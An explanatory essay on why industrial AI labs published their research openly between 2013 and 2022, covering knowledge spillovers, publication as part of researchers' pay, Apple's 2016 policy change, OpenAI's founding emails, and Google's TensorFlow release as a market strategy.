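# Why industry AI labs published their methods openly, and whether the reasons still hold

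## What AI companies published, and why it needs explaining

From about 2013 to 2022, the largest industrial AI laboratories, at Google, Facebook (now Meta), Microsoft and OpenAI, published most of the methods they invented. Anyone could read the papers, and competitors used the methods. *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024) recounts that American technology firms hired many university computer scientists in the mid-2010s and let them keep publishing. Facebook announced its laboratory in December 2013, headed by Yann LeCun, a New York University professor (*Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab*, 2013). Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, went to NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, to recruit for it, according to Meta (2023).

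The best-known case is the transformer, a design for neural networks that read and write text. Google researchers described it in a June 2017 paper. OpenAI used it to build the large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) behind ChatGPT, the chatbot it launched in November 2022. Google had patented parts of the technology, but "nobody pays Google for it", according to Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta. He is quoted in the China Science Daily report *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper") (许, 2026).

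Industry's share of AI papers rose and then slipped. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) puts the share with industry funding at under 2% in 2015 and over 11% in 2020, with a slight decline since. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) looked at authors' employers instead of funding and found that industry's share at five leading conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021. Neither count distinguishes papers on a company's best methods from papers on its lesser ones.

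### Four things a company can disclose

A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train it by feeding it examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights. A company that has trained a network can release a paper, the code, the weights or the full training recipe, and each lets a rival do something different.

Publishing a method means describing how a model or technique works in enough detail for another skilled team to repeat it. That team still has to write its own software, find its own data and pay for its own computers, and it may fail. The success rates that Coakley and colleagues collect from earlier work vary widely. One researcher, Raff, tried to rebuild the algorithms in 255 papers from scratch and succeeded for 63.4% of them. A team led by Gundersen reached the published conclusions for only 5 of 15 papers that supplied data but no code.

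Code is the software itself, both the training code that produces a model and the inference code that runs a finished one. Gundersen's team succeeded with 6 of the 7 papers that came with both code and data, a much higher rate than for the other papers, though the sample of 22 is too small for the exact rates to be reliable. Code mostly saves a rival time. Coakley and colleagues argue that if a paper already describes the implementation fully, adding the code reveals no further secrets and only speeds up follow-up work. But the code often contains details that the text leaves out.

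Companies decide separately whether to publish a paper and whether to release its code. Until 2017, papers with an industry author tended to supply code, data and experimental details less fully than academic papers did. From 2018 they tended to do so more fully, but their share of all papers fell after 2021. One explanation Coakley and colleagues offer is that companies now mainly submit conference papers on work that no longer gives them an edge.

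A model's weights are its trained parameters, the finished product of development. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whereas outsiders can use a closed model only through the company's own service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A rival that downloads open weights pays none of that. It can run the model on its own machines, fine-tune it (train it a little further for its own purposes), and, if the license allows, sell the result. The developer cannot take the release back because copies are already on other people's computers.

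Yet a rival learns rather little from open weights about how to make the next model. The developers of Llama (Meta's family of language models) and of DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek) withheld their training data and much of their training procedure, according to *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek* (2025). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users cannot rebuild a model from scratch without its training code and data. DeepSeek published a paper alongside R1's weights, but engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, still started the *Open R1* project to build "the missing pieces" of the training process.

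A full training recipe supplies those pieces: the data, the training code, the settings and the intermediate versions of the model. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released its Olmo 3 models this way. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that training the larger version took about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure covers little more than running the best recipe after the team had found it, and a rival with the recipe can skip most of the search.

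Companies often overstate their openness by calling a release of weights alone "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks AI developers for weights, architecture, inference code and detailed information about the training data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that people still disagree about whether information about the data is enough without the data itself.

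### The puzzle

Research is expensive, and once a company publishes a result, rivals and others can use it without paying. Economists call this kind of benefit a spillover. A firm that wants only profit should keep its results secret or do less research.

There is good evidence that companies respond to rivals' use of their published research. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, examined 800,000 papers that American companies published between 1980 and 2015. They treated citations in a company's own patents as a sign that it was using its science, and citations in competitors' patents as a sign of spillover. Companies published more when they used the science themselves and less when rivals used it. In 1990 rivals' patents cited a company's science about as often as its own patents did, but by 2015 they cited it twice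 as often, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021).

In the working-paper version, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) set the reasoning out as a small model. Firm 0 does an amount of research r₀, which makes innovation cheaper for itself and, through spillover, for its rival, firm 1. It adds research until

(∂Π₀/∂d₁)(∂d₁/∂r₀) − d₀(∂φ/∂r₀) − γ = 0

Here Π₀ is firm 0's profit in the product market, d₀ and d₁ are the two firms' amounts of innovation, φ is firm 0's cost per unit of innovation, and γ is the price of a unit of research. The first term, the spillover cost, is normally negative because more research helps the rival innovate, which reduces firm 0's profit. The middle term is the benefit from research lowering φ. Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto produced plenty of both spillovers and benefits. Its discoveries went to Apple, Microsoft and 3Com, but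 the laser printer, which was close to Xerox's own business, paid back the investment for a time. The working paper presents its statistical results as a pattern that fits the model, not as proof of cause and effect.

However, the model assumes that firm 1 can learn from whatever firm 0 discovers, so firm 0 chooses only how much to discover. An AI company can also do the research and keep the results secret.

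John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, looked at 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion and found that over half had never led a single paper or preprint, Xu reports. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many start-ups announce their work. The result did not surprise Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas, because a drug company can publish a finding and still have a patent to protect it, while an AI company often gains little by disclosing. The big laboratories' decade of openness therefore looks odd even within their own industry.

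### Why firms in other industries publish

Drug, chemical and electronics companies were publishing science long before anyone had an AI laboratory to run. Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues (2022), in *Why do firms publish?*, reviewed 164 studies of the habit and sorted the reasons into five incentives:

- Publishing gives a firm access to outside knowledge. Academics share data and early findings with company scientists who share in return, and a published problem may attract university groups to work on it at their own expense.
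- It attracts and retains researchers, who want a reputation among their peers. Some will even take lower pay for the right to publish.
- It supports a patent strategy. Once a result is in print a rival can no longer patent it, so a firm may publish to keep a field open for itself, as the drug company Merck did with human gene sequences in 1994.
- It builds reputation. Investors and partners cannot easily judge a firm's research from outside, and acceptance by a good journal tells them that independent experts have checked it.
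- It supports sales. Doctors trust a journal article more than a brochure, and in some industries regulators want published evidence before they approve a product.

Access to knowledge and the hiring of researchers each come up in about a third of the studies, reputation in 27%, patents in 21% and sales in 17%. Those shares measure what scholars chose to write about, which is a poor guide to what motivates companies. Most of the firm-level studies also cover a single industry, typically one such as pharmaceuticals or biotechnology, so for AI the list is best read as a set of possible reasons.

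### A rule for when publishing pays

The incentives and the spillover problem fit into one comparison. A company publishes a method when

hiring + reputation + outside improvements + sales of complements > months of lead time lost × value of a month's lead × chance that rivals would not have found the method soon anyway

The left side adds up the gains. Hiring is what the company saves or earns because good researchers join and stay. Reputation is its standing with investors, customers and academics. Outside improvements are other people's corrections and extensions that the company can use in its own work. A complement is a product that people want more of when another product gets cheaper, as free apps bring in more advertising. Patent strategy has no term because, judging by the transformer, it matters little in AI.

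The right side is the expected loss. Lead time is the period during which only the inventor of a method can use it. Secrets eventually get out because researchers change jobs and rivals take products apart. The months lost by publishing are therefore the time the secret would have held minus the time a rival needs to catch up after publication. That catch-up time depends on what is published. A rival working from a paper has to rebuild the method, code shortens that work, and open weights can be used the same day. It can therefore easily be worth publishing a paper about a method without releasing the code or weights.

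The value of a month's lead is the extra profit from being the only company using the method for that month. It is close to zero for a method that isn't used in any product, but may be enormous for one that determines which chatbot people pay for. The last term reduces the estimated loss to account for independent discovery. If several laboratories are working on the same idea, one of them will probably find it soon, so the company would probably lose its lead even if it kept the method secret.

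All this describes a company that counts only its own profit. Leaders who believe in open science would also count benefits that never appear in the company's accounts, and those who worry about misuse would include the harm to people outside the company. Outsiders can rarely measure any of these gains and losses, but they can often tell whether one has grown or shrunk.

### From 2013 to late 2026

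Hemmadi dates the turn away from publishing to the success of ChatGPT. By 2026 the argument had extended to papers written outside the companies. Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, citing Reuters, that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a say over what outside testers of their models may publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

| Date | Event | Source |
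|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Facebook announces its AI laboratory | *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* |
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer | Hemmadi |
| 2018–2021 | Industry's share of conference papers peaks | Coakley and colleagues |
| 2019 | OpenAI releases the weights of GPT-2, a language model | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | Hemmadi |
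| 2023 | Meta releases Llama, then Llama 2 | Meta |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 with open weights | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases gpt-oss, its first open weights since GPT-2 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| October 2026 | Reuters reports on the outside evaluators | Stan |

People disagree about which reason for publishing mattered most. One view is that companies short of talent had to let researchers publish in order to hire them. Another is that companies gave research away to shape the market, lowering the price of rivals' products and making their own complementary products more valuable. Meta's leaders have said that open research produces better work. Skeptics answer that companies were open only while the methods earned little, and point to Google DeepMind's embargo on some of its research, a fixed delay before an approved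 paper may appear. Some researchers want companies to withhold whatever could help people do harm, while others reply that secrecy keeps outsiders from finding the dangers. People also disagree about whether researchers still have the bargaining power to make a frontier lab (a company training models at or near the highest capability of the day) publish, and whether openness now benefits mainly companies that are behind.

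## Publication as part of a researcher's pay

In the mid-2010s, few researchers could push neural networks much further. Most of them had trained in universities, and several rich companies were competing to hire them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, said in Bloomberg's *Apple’s Secrecy Hurts Its AI Software Development* (2015) that the strongest researchers "don't want to go into a closed environment where it's all secret". If Bengio was right, companies attracted researchers partly with money and partly with permission to publish, and a company that refused permission had to pay more or hire weaker researchers.

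### What researchers get from a paper

Researchers can use their published papers to prove their ability to future employers. When a company keeps a method secret, it also hides who invented it, so the inventor has little to show at an interview. Yann LeCun made this point in November 2016 while explaining how he hired for Facebook's laboratory. According to Business Insider, he said that "the currency of the career as a scientist is the intellectual impact", and that employers who stop scientists from talking about their work "basically ruin their career".

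Publishing also makes it easier for industry researchers to return to a university, because universities choose professors largely by their publications. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed the careers of about 150,000 computer scientists. People in industry who published in a given year were more likely than their colleagues to be working in academia the next year. Some of them may have published because they already planned to leave.

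Researchers also value prestige. Bengio thought that candidates compared employers by their future colleagues, their freedom and whether they would remain part of the scientific community. Trevor Darrell, who managed a machine-learning research center at the University of California, Berkeley, told Bloomberg that top students cared most about remaining part of that community, including being able to keep publishing. Prestige also helps a laboratory grow, because if candidates care about their future colleagues, a few famous hires make the next ones easier.

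All three men had an interest in saying this. Bengio and Darrell worked in universities, which benefit when companies share their research, and LeCun was competing with secretive companies for staff. But they also knew the candidates well, and LeCun was spending Facebook's money on the assumption that the claim was true.

A publication record gives an employer an easy test of talent, since a conference's reviewers have already done some of the checking. But a company can use this test without publishing anything itself, by reading papers from universities and rival laboratories and making offers to their authors. The usefulness of papers in hiring therefore explains why researchers want to have published, but not why a company would let them continue, unless they would otherwise turn down the job or demand more money.

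### How much less researchers accept

A compensating differential is extra pay that makes up for an unpleasant feature of a job, such as danger. A ban on publishing may be another such feature. *The Price of Silence*, by Sauermann and Roach, starts from a 2004 finding by the economist Scott Stern that firms restricting publication offer higher wages.

Stern's difficulty was that firms that allow publishing may also employ better scientists, who would earn more anywhere. Suppose a secretive firm would pay scientist A $100,000 and scientist B $150,000, and that both would take 10% less at a firm that let them publish. The open firm hires B for $135,000 and the secretive firm hires A for $100,000. Someone comparing the two salaries would conclude that scientists earn $35,000 more where they can publish, even though B gave up $15,000 to publish and A would have given up $10,000.

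Stern got around this by collecting several job offers made to the same person. In simplified form, the offer that firm j makes to scientist i is

wᵢⱼ = aᵢ + b·pⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is whatever makes scientist i valuable to every employer, pⱼ is 1 if firm j allows publishing and 0 if it doesn't, and eᵢⱼ is everything else about the offer. Subtracting one of the scientist's offers from another removes aᵢ, because it is the same in both. That leaves b, the effect of permission to publish, plus noise from the other differences between the jobs. Stern found that postdoctoral biologists received lower offers from firms more committed to science. The result held when he looked only at offers from employers other than universities, but it depended heavily on comparing offers made to the same person.

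The design controls for differences between people better than for differences between jobs. A firm that lets its scientists publish may also give them better equipment or more freedom to choose projects, and scientists may accept some of the lower pay in return for those benefits. The offers were also made to biologists in the 1990s, so the results may not apply to AI researchers in 2016, whom several companies were trying to hire at once.

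*How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) puts the pay gap between academic and industrial scientists at 28%, or 13% after adjusting for self-selection and differences between the people. The gap reflects every difference between universities and companies, so it is only a rough proxy for the pay researchers would give up to be able to publish. If a secretive laboratory would pay a researcher $300,000, a 13% discount means that a laboratory that allowed publishing could offer $261,000 and be just as attractive, saving $39,000 a year. For 100 such researchers, it would save $3.9 million a year, or $8.4 million with a 28% discount.

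Those sums are small for Google or Facebook. They would make up for giving away a few minor methods, but not one that determines which chatbot people pay for. Hiring can therefore explain why companies published valuable methods only if the best researchers would otherwise have refused to join, or if companies did not know in advance which methods would be valuable.

### Not everyone wants to publish

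Sauermann and Roach surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work for *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014). Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates put a higher price on publishing if they cared about recognition from their peers or about contributing to society, and a lower one if they cared about money.

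For *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 young life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at firms that differed only in how much they let scientists publish. This isolates the effect of publishing more cleanly than real job offers can. But the answers were hypothetical, and people may settle for less or demand more when they have an actual offer. Some respondents regarded writing papers as a burden.

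A company could therefore stay secretive without raising salaries by hiring scientists who don't care about publishing. But Sauermann and Roach point out that abler scientists tend to care more. In the 2014 survey, candidates who rated their own ability highly, and those from top institutions, asked for more money to give up publishing. These measures of talent are imperfect, but they are close to what a recruiter sees. Sauermann and Roach conclude that firms are unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish.

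In an earlier working paper, Sauermann and Roach (2011) found that more able scientists expected higher pay than others even when they could publish, and higher pay still when they couldn't. That fits Stern's result. In the example above, scientist B takes a 10% pay cut to publish and still costs more than scientist A does anywhere.

AI laboratories probably faced stronger demands from researchers to be allowed to publish than most industrial employers did. Roach and Sauermann (2010) found in *A taste for science?* that PhD students who prefer industry have a weaker "taste for science" and care more about salary than those who prefer academia. An ordinary company recruits mainly from the first group, but Facebook and Google were trying to hire professors and people who could have become professors.

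Researchers' reasons for publishing also affect how long an employer benefits. A researcher who wants to advance science may accept lower pay indefinitely, but one who publishes to get a better job will, if it works, ask for a raise or leave, and the company will have helped make them known to its rivals.

### Hiring by the published record

Miserocchi and colleagues have the most direct evidence on AI. They matched papers from 89 computer science conferences with the job histories their authors posted online, and defined "top firms" as Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. Among people who finished a PhD in 2005, about 5% worked at a top firm three years later and 26% held tenure-track posts, the university jobs that can become permanent. For 2020 graduates, the figures were 11% and 15%.

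Each AI paper that someone published before finishing a PhD was associated with a 0.7 percentage point higher chance of starting at a top firm, an increase of 9% relative to the average. Papers in other areas of computer science were associated with academic jobs instead. These correlations can't separate what firms want from what researchers want, since people who hope to work at Google may choose to write AI papers.

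To separate the two, Miserocchi and colleagues used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading AI conferences. ICLR publishes all submissions, including rejected ones, with their reviewers' scores. Reviewers score papers from 1 to 10, and a 6 means marginal acceptance. Most papers averaging below 5 were rejected and more than 80% of those above 6.5 were accepted, but decisions on papers between those scores depended a good deal on the editor. NeurIPS tested the consistency of its own decisions in 2014 by having papers judged twice, and 60% of the accepted papers were rejected the second time. Acceptance near the borderline is therefore partly luck, which makes it useful for measuring how a publication affects a career.

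The comparison covered about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. Its main estimates left out anyone who already worked at a top firm. Accepted and rejected authors differed, so Miserocchi and colleagues gave more weight to the rejected authors who most resembled the accepted ones in reviewers' scores, age, education, earlier papers and earlier jobs. They then compared how the two groups' employment changed after the decision.

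| Group | Time after the conference | Effect of acceptance on working at a top firm |
|---|---|---|
| All authors | 1 year | +2.9 points |
| All authors | 2 to 3 years | +4.5 to 6.7 points |
| Students and postdocs | 3 years | +9.4 points |
| Other academics | 1 to 3 years | about +2 points |

Without the weighting, the average effect was 2.4 percentage points, still a 54% increase over the rate at which rejected authors moved to top firms. Even after weighting, accepted papers scored slightly higher on average, by 0.38 points, so better work may explain a little of the difference. The lasting gain at top firms went mainly to men. Among women who were students or postdocs, acceptance instead raised the chance of a tenure-track job by about 7 percentage points within one to two years.

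Companies act as though they know this. They pay $5,000 to $100,000 to sponsor ICLR, which gets them a booth and a chance to meet authors. Alphabet, Amazon and Facebook sponsored it every year from 2017 to 2025.

Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined top firms with people who took tenure-track posts. Five years after the move, those at the firms were publishing about 57% less relative to the academics, with drops of 46% in AI papers and 65% in other computer science papers. Scaled up, that is roughly 1,050 fewer AI papers a year and 1,978 fewer papers in other areas.

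Those totals are rough, as Miserocchi and colleagues say. Researchers who went to companies had been publishing unusually fast beforehand. They may have done so to get hired and would have slowed down anyway, in which case the estimate is too high. If they would instead have kept speeding up, it is too low. The comparison group matters too, because people on the tenure track have to publish to keep their jobs. A researcher at Google may publish fewer papers because a manager blocks publication, or because there is a product to build and no tenure committee to satisfy.

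So top firms clearly hire researchers with strong publication records, but it is much less clear that they had to let them keep publishing. Many researchers took jobs in which they published far less than their academic peers, and few would have done so if they had insisted on keeping their old rate of publication. They still published some work, and they became relatively more likely to write AI papers that ranked in the most-cited tenth. That pattern suits researchers who prefer a few well-known papers to a long list, and companies that want prestige without describing everything they do. Most of the papers in the data predate large language models, so the pattern largely reflects the open decade.

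Publishing also seems to do little to keep people at the top firms, where Miserocchi and colleagues found no correlation between publishing in one year and staying for the next. At smaller companies, people who published an AI paper were about twice as likely to move to a top firm the following year as colleagues who hadn't. A small laboratory that allows publishing may therefore recruit well but then lose its best people to top firms such as Google.

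### Apple changes its policy

Apple is the closest case to a test of the hiring explanation, because it tried secrecy first. In October 2015, Richard Zemel, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, called the company "off the scale in terms of secrecy" in a Bloomberg article reported by 9to5Mac (2015). Sergey Levine, a researcher at Google and Berkeley, told Bloomberg that it was very hard to do science under such conditions. The same month, Google announced a residency program built around AI research and publication.

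Money alone doesn't seem to have solved Apple's recruiting problem. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk, who was then helping to fund it, about what rivals were paying. He said Apple was "a bit desperate" and was offering people $550,000 in cash, but he didn't think "anyone good" was accepting. OpenAI's own standard offer was a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. This is secondhand information from a competitor, and candidates had other reasons to prefer OpenAI, such as its mission and its staff. But Brockman was writing privately to settle what OpenAI should pay, so he had good reason to get it right.

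Apple gave way that December. Russ Salakhutdinov, its director of AI research and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, used a single slide at the NeurIPS conference to announce that its researchers would start to publish, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Apple’s AI team publishes its first research paper* (2016). He said the aim was to attract and keep talented people, as SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) reported. Engadget's *Apple will publish its AI research* (2016) had suggested the same reason and said the change would probably help most with professors.

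The first paper came out within weeks. In it, Ashish Shrivastava and colleagues at Apple described a way to train neural networks with simulated images. Reisinger (2016) reports in *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper* that they had submitted it on November 15, so Apple had evidently decided to publish before it told the conference.

Apple's case is good evidence that the need to hire researchers could make a reluctant company publish something. Apple had a strong habit of secrecy, had trouble recruiting, and gave recruitment as its reason for changing. The case is weaker evidence that hiring could make a company publish its best methods, because Apple made its money from devices, and a paper on simulated images did little to help anyone build a better phone.

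### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to share its research widely. Its founders often discussed hiring in their emails that winter. Brockman wanted the launch announcement to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk thought attracting top talent was the whole point of the announcement.

The plainest statement that openness helped with recruitment came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, on January 2, 2016. Musk had forwarded his co-founders a message he had received, which argued that giving AI away could make the world less safe. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added in parentheses that sharing everything was "the right strategy in the short and possibly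 medium term for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) released the email while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The main text of OpenAI's post quotes Sutskever on becoming less open but cuts the sentence off before the part about recruitment. OpenAI wanted to show that Musk had accepted secrecy from the start, and the omitted words didn't support that claim.

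Sutskever's remark carries weight because he wrote it for his co-founders rather than for the public. He also treated the recruitment benefit as temporary. A company that publishes to hire can stop once it has the people it needs or can attract them in some other way.

The founders also gave a reason besides recruitment. In March 2016 Brockman wrote, in a draft answer to a magazine's fact checker, that giving research away was, for the time being, the best way to benefit the world. For a while both reasons supported publishing openly, so we can't tell from OpenAI's behavior in those years which mattered more.

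OpenAI also had to raise salaries despite its openness. In an early draft of its launch announcement, it acknowledged that its pay was low compared with other offers. Then Sam Altman, another co-founder, heard that DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, was preparing large counteroffers, and the day after the launch OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary from $175,000 to $275,000. Google's researchers could publish as well. Once every serious bidder allows publishing, they have to compete on money, colleagues and mission again. A company that withdrew permission would still stand out for not allowing it, as Apple had.

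### Whether publishing improves the research

Aaron Hertzmann, a computer graphics researcher who has worked at Pixar and several other companies, agrees in *Why Industry Research Labs Should Publish* (2023) that a laboratory must let good researchers publish if it wants to hire and keep them. But he calls it a big mistake to treat publication as a benefit like vacation time. His main reason for publishing is that it makes the research better.

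The alternative he has in mind is a laboratory whose researchers write internal reports that only colleagues can see. Few people read such reports and nobody holds them to much of a standard, so researchers can ignore an awkward question or a paper that anticipated their idea, which outside reviewers don't let them do. SIGGRAPH, the main computer graphics conference, rejected one of Hertzmann's papers in 2004, partly because it handled some of the physics crudely. He and his co-authors had thought the flaw unimportant, but they fixed it and the conference accepted the paper the next year. He considers the new version far better.

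Publishing can also help a company's teams find work done elsewhere in the company. In a story Hertzmann heard about the Kinect, Microsoft's motion-sensing game controller, the engineers couldn't get the software to recognize body positions reliably. They searched online for papers on the problem and found that some of the best came from Microsoft's own research laboratory. The academics who criticized Apple in 2015 blamed some of the failings of Apple Maps on AI teams that were cut off even from other teams inside the company, 9to5Mac reported.

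In another of Hertzmann's examples, an IBM researcher published the original paper on relational databases in 1970, but nobody at IBM paid attention. Larry Ellison read it and founded Oracle. IBM then saw that there was a market and built a profitable database of its own. Hertzmann concludes that IBM made money from the idea only because it had published it. But publishing it also created a major competitor, which is an example of the spillover problem.

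If publication is only a perk, a company can replace it with money, and the sums above suggest that a rich company could afford to. If Hertzmann is right, secrecy also makes the work worse, even when the researchers are content, and a higher salary can't fix that. LeCun said that publishing at Facebook's laboratory was "a requirement", which supports Hertzmann, since employers don't normally have to require people to accept a perk. Sauermann and Roach also suggest that some firms may want publications more than some of their scientists do. However, a requirement also reassures applicants, because managers can't quietly withdraw it project by project.

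Hertzmann offers his argument as opinion, based mostly on personal experience and stories from other laboratories. He acknowledges that research aimed at a single goal, such as putting a person on the moon, can succeed without publication, because everyone can see whether it is working. His argument is about open-ended research, where nobody knows in advance which project will succeed and outside criticism is one of the few checks available. A company that moves its researchers from open-ended projects to building one large model loses much of that reason to publish, even if the researchers still want to.

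## Publication as a way to shape the market

In November 2015 Google released TensorFlow, the program its own engineers used to build and train neural networks, and let anyone use it for free. Hiring only partly explains the release, because researchers need papers to build a career but don't need their employer to give away finished software. Business strategy may explain the rest. Google earned its money mainly from advertising and could expect to earn more if AI tools became cheap and worked the way Google's did.

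### Why a company would make someone else's product free

Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft product manager, gave the best-known version of the argument in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on his blog Joel on Software. He starts from the textbook point that demand for a product rises when its complements get cheaper. For example, cheaper flights to Miami increase demand for hotel rooms there. A company therefore wants its complements to be as cheap as possible. The lowest sustainable price is the commodity price, which arises when many competitors sell indistinguishable products. Spolsky concludes that smart companies try to commoditize their complements.

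Microsoft did this with the personal computer. It deliberately gave IBM a non-exclusive license to its operating system so it could sell the same system to every other manufacturer. The manufacturers then competed until computers were cheap, and each computer needed a copy of Microsoft's software. Spolsky explains IBM's later spending on open-source software the same way. IBM was becoming a consulting company, and consulting is a complement of business software.

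An earlier IBM decision is closer to publishing a method, and it shows that a company that publishes can't control which products other people will make cheaper. IBM documented how the parts of its PC connected so that other companies could make memory cards and printers for it. They did, and cheap add-ins increased demand for PCs. But manufacturers also used the documentation to clone the PC, and IBM's own product became a commodity too.

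Google's managers could easily have known the argument. Gwern notes in *Laws of Tech* that Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian discussed the idea at length in their 1999 book, *Information Rules*, and Varian later became Google's chief economist.

### A worked example

Suppose a start-up sells speech-recognition software to businesses for $5,000 a year, and each customer spends another $20,000 a year renting computers to run it. A large cloud company rents computers to half of these customers and earns $8,000 a year in profit from each. Its researchers then invent a method as good as the start-up's, and the company has to decide whether to sell software based on the method or give it away. Free software would cut each customer's total yearly bill from $25,000 to $20,000, which might raise the number of customers from 10,000 to 14,000. These numbers are invented.

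| | Start-up sells the software | Cloud company gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Price of software | $5,000 | $0 |
| Customers | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| Customers renting from the cloud company | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Cloud company's profit on computing | $40 million | $56 million |
| Start-up's revenue | $50 million | $0 |

The cloud company gains $16 million a year by giving the software away. If it instead charged $5,000 and took a fifth of the start-up's sales, it would earn $10 million, ignoring the small cost of supplying each copy. So it does better to give the software away. In general, giving a method away pays when

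G > s × R

Here G is the extra profit on the complement, R is the revenue the rival hopes to earn from the method, and s is the share of that revenue the company could win by selling its own version. With G at $16 million and s at one fifth, the two sides are equal when R is $80 million. If R is higher and G stays the same, the company should sell.

The answer depends heavily on the other two numbers. In this example, a company that could win half of the software market should sell, because it breaks even at only $32 million. A company with a tenth of the computing market should also sell, because most of the new customers would rent from its competitors and it would gain only $3.2 million.

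An advertising company benefits less directly. Cheap speech recognition makes phones easier to use, so people search and watch more, and see more advertisements. The company also has reason to keep the start-up from becoming the only supplier, because the start-up could then raise its price and take more of what customers would have spent on everything else. Spolsky similarly argues that Netscape had reason to keep its browser alive even when Microsoft's was free, because a monopolist could later have made using the web more expensive.

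Spolsky also warns that free software still has costs, because customers have to install it, learn it and convert their old systems. If that costs as much as the license did, the extra 4,000 customers never appear.

### How TensorFlow gave Google influence

Jeff Dean and Rajat Monga, who led the work on TensorFlow at Google, gave a practical reason for releasing it (*TensorFlow*, 2015). Google's previous machine learning system, DistBelief, depended so heavily on the company's internal infrastructure that researchers could hardly share their code with anyone outside. TensorFlow could run without that infrastructure, and Google released it under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets people use, change and sell the software. In the announcement on its main blog, Google said it hoped people would exchange ideas faster "through working code rather than just research papers".

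Google already knew what could happen when it released only a paper. In 2004 it had described MapReduce, a system for processing huge amounts of data on many computers at once. Some people at Google worried that the paper would help competitors, according to ezyang (2012), a programmer who blogged about Dean's work. Google published it anyway, and outsiders wrote their own versions, most famously Hadoop. Cutts, a Google engineer, thought the outside versions had run into problems that Google might already have solved (Search Engine Roundtable, *Matt Cutts*). An industry grew up around Google's idea but used other people's code, whereas with TensorFlow outsiders started from Google's code.

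When Google released TensorFlow, researchers could already use Torch, Caffe and Theano for free, as Wired Campus noted in *What Google's New Open-Source Software Means for Artificial-Intelligence Research*. Google therefore had no paid competitor to undercut, but it could gain influence over the standard. Wired Campus reported that Google wanted computer scientists to adopt TensorFlow as the standard platform for their own experiments. *Celebrating TensorFlow's First Year* (Stone, 2016) described it as the most popular machine-learning project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

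Once universities adopt a company's tool, they train its future employees at no cost to the company. Christopher Manning, a Stanford computer scientist, made this point in *The Search Giant Is Making Its AI Open Source* (2015). "Google is not a charity," he said, and it must have occurred to the company that PhD students would already like its tools. If a researcher paid $300,000 a year would otherwise spend two months learning an in-house system, the company saves $50,000 in salary, or $5 million for every 100 such hires.

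Outsiders also fix and extend the tool. Dean told WIRED, in *Google Just Open Sourced TensorFlow, Its Artificial Intelligence Engine* (2015), that he hoped other people would help build and improve it. Stone reports that more than 480 people contributed in the first year, including independent programmers and senior developers at other large companies. That count includes Google's own staff, so it doesn't measure how much of the work Google got for free.

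Suppliers then have a reason to adapt their products to the tool. A company whose chips run the most popular framework slowly will lose customers, so it pays engineers to make the framework run faster on them. Google was also a supplier: it had designed chips for TensorFlow, called Tensor Processing Units, and by the end of the first year it was selling TensorFlow as a managed service on its cloud. A developer who had learned TensorFlow at university could become a paying customer without learning a new framework.

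Google's strategy worked much better at keeping AI software cheap than at controlling it. By about 2020 PyTorch, a free framework from Facebook, had overtaken Google's TensorFlow in research papers, and Google lost much of its influence over what students learned and what suppliers supported. But because PyTorch was also free, nobody could charge Google's cloud customers for the software they needed.

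Some of Google's developers continued to think in these terms. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne et al., 2025) describes a leaked memo in which they warned that the company had "no moat" against open-source models and urged it to own the ecosystem. The memo shows what some developers believed, but they were trying to persuade the company, not describing its policy.

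### What the company keeps to itself

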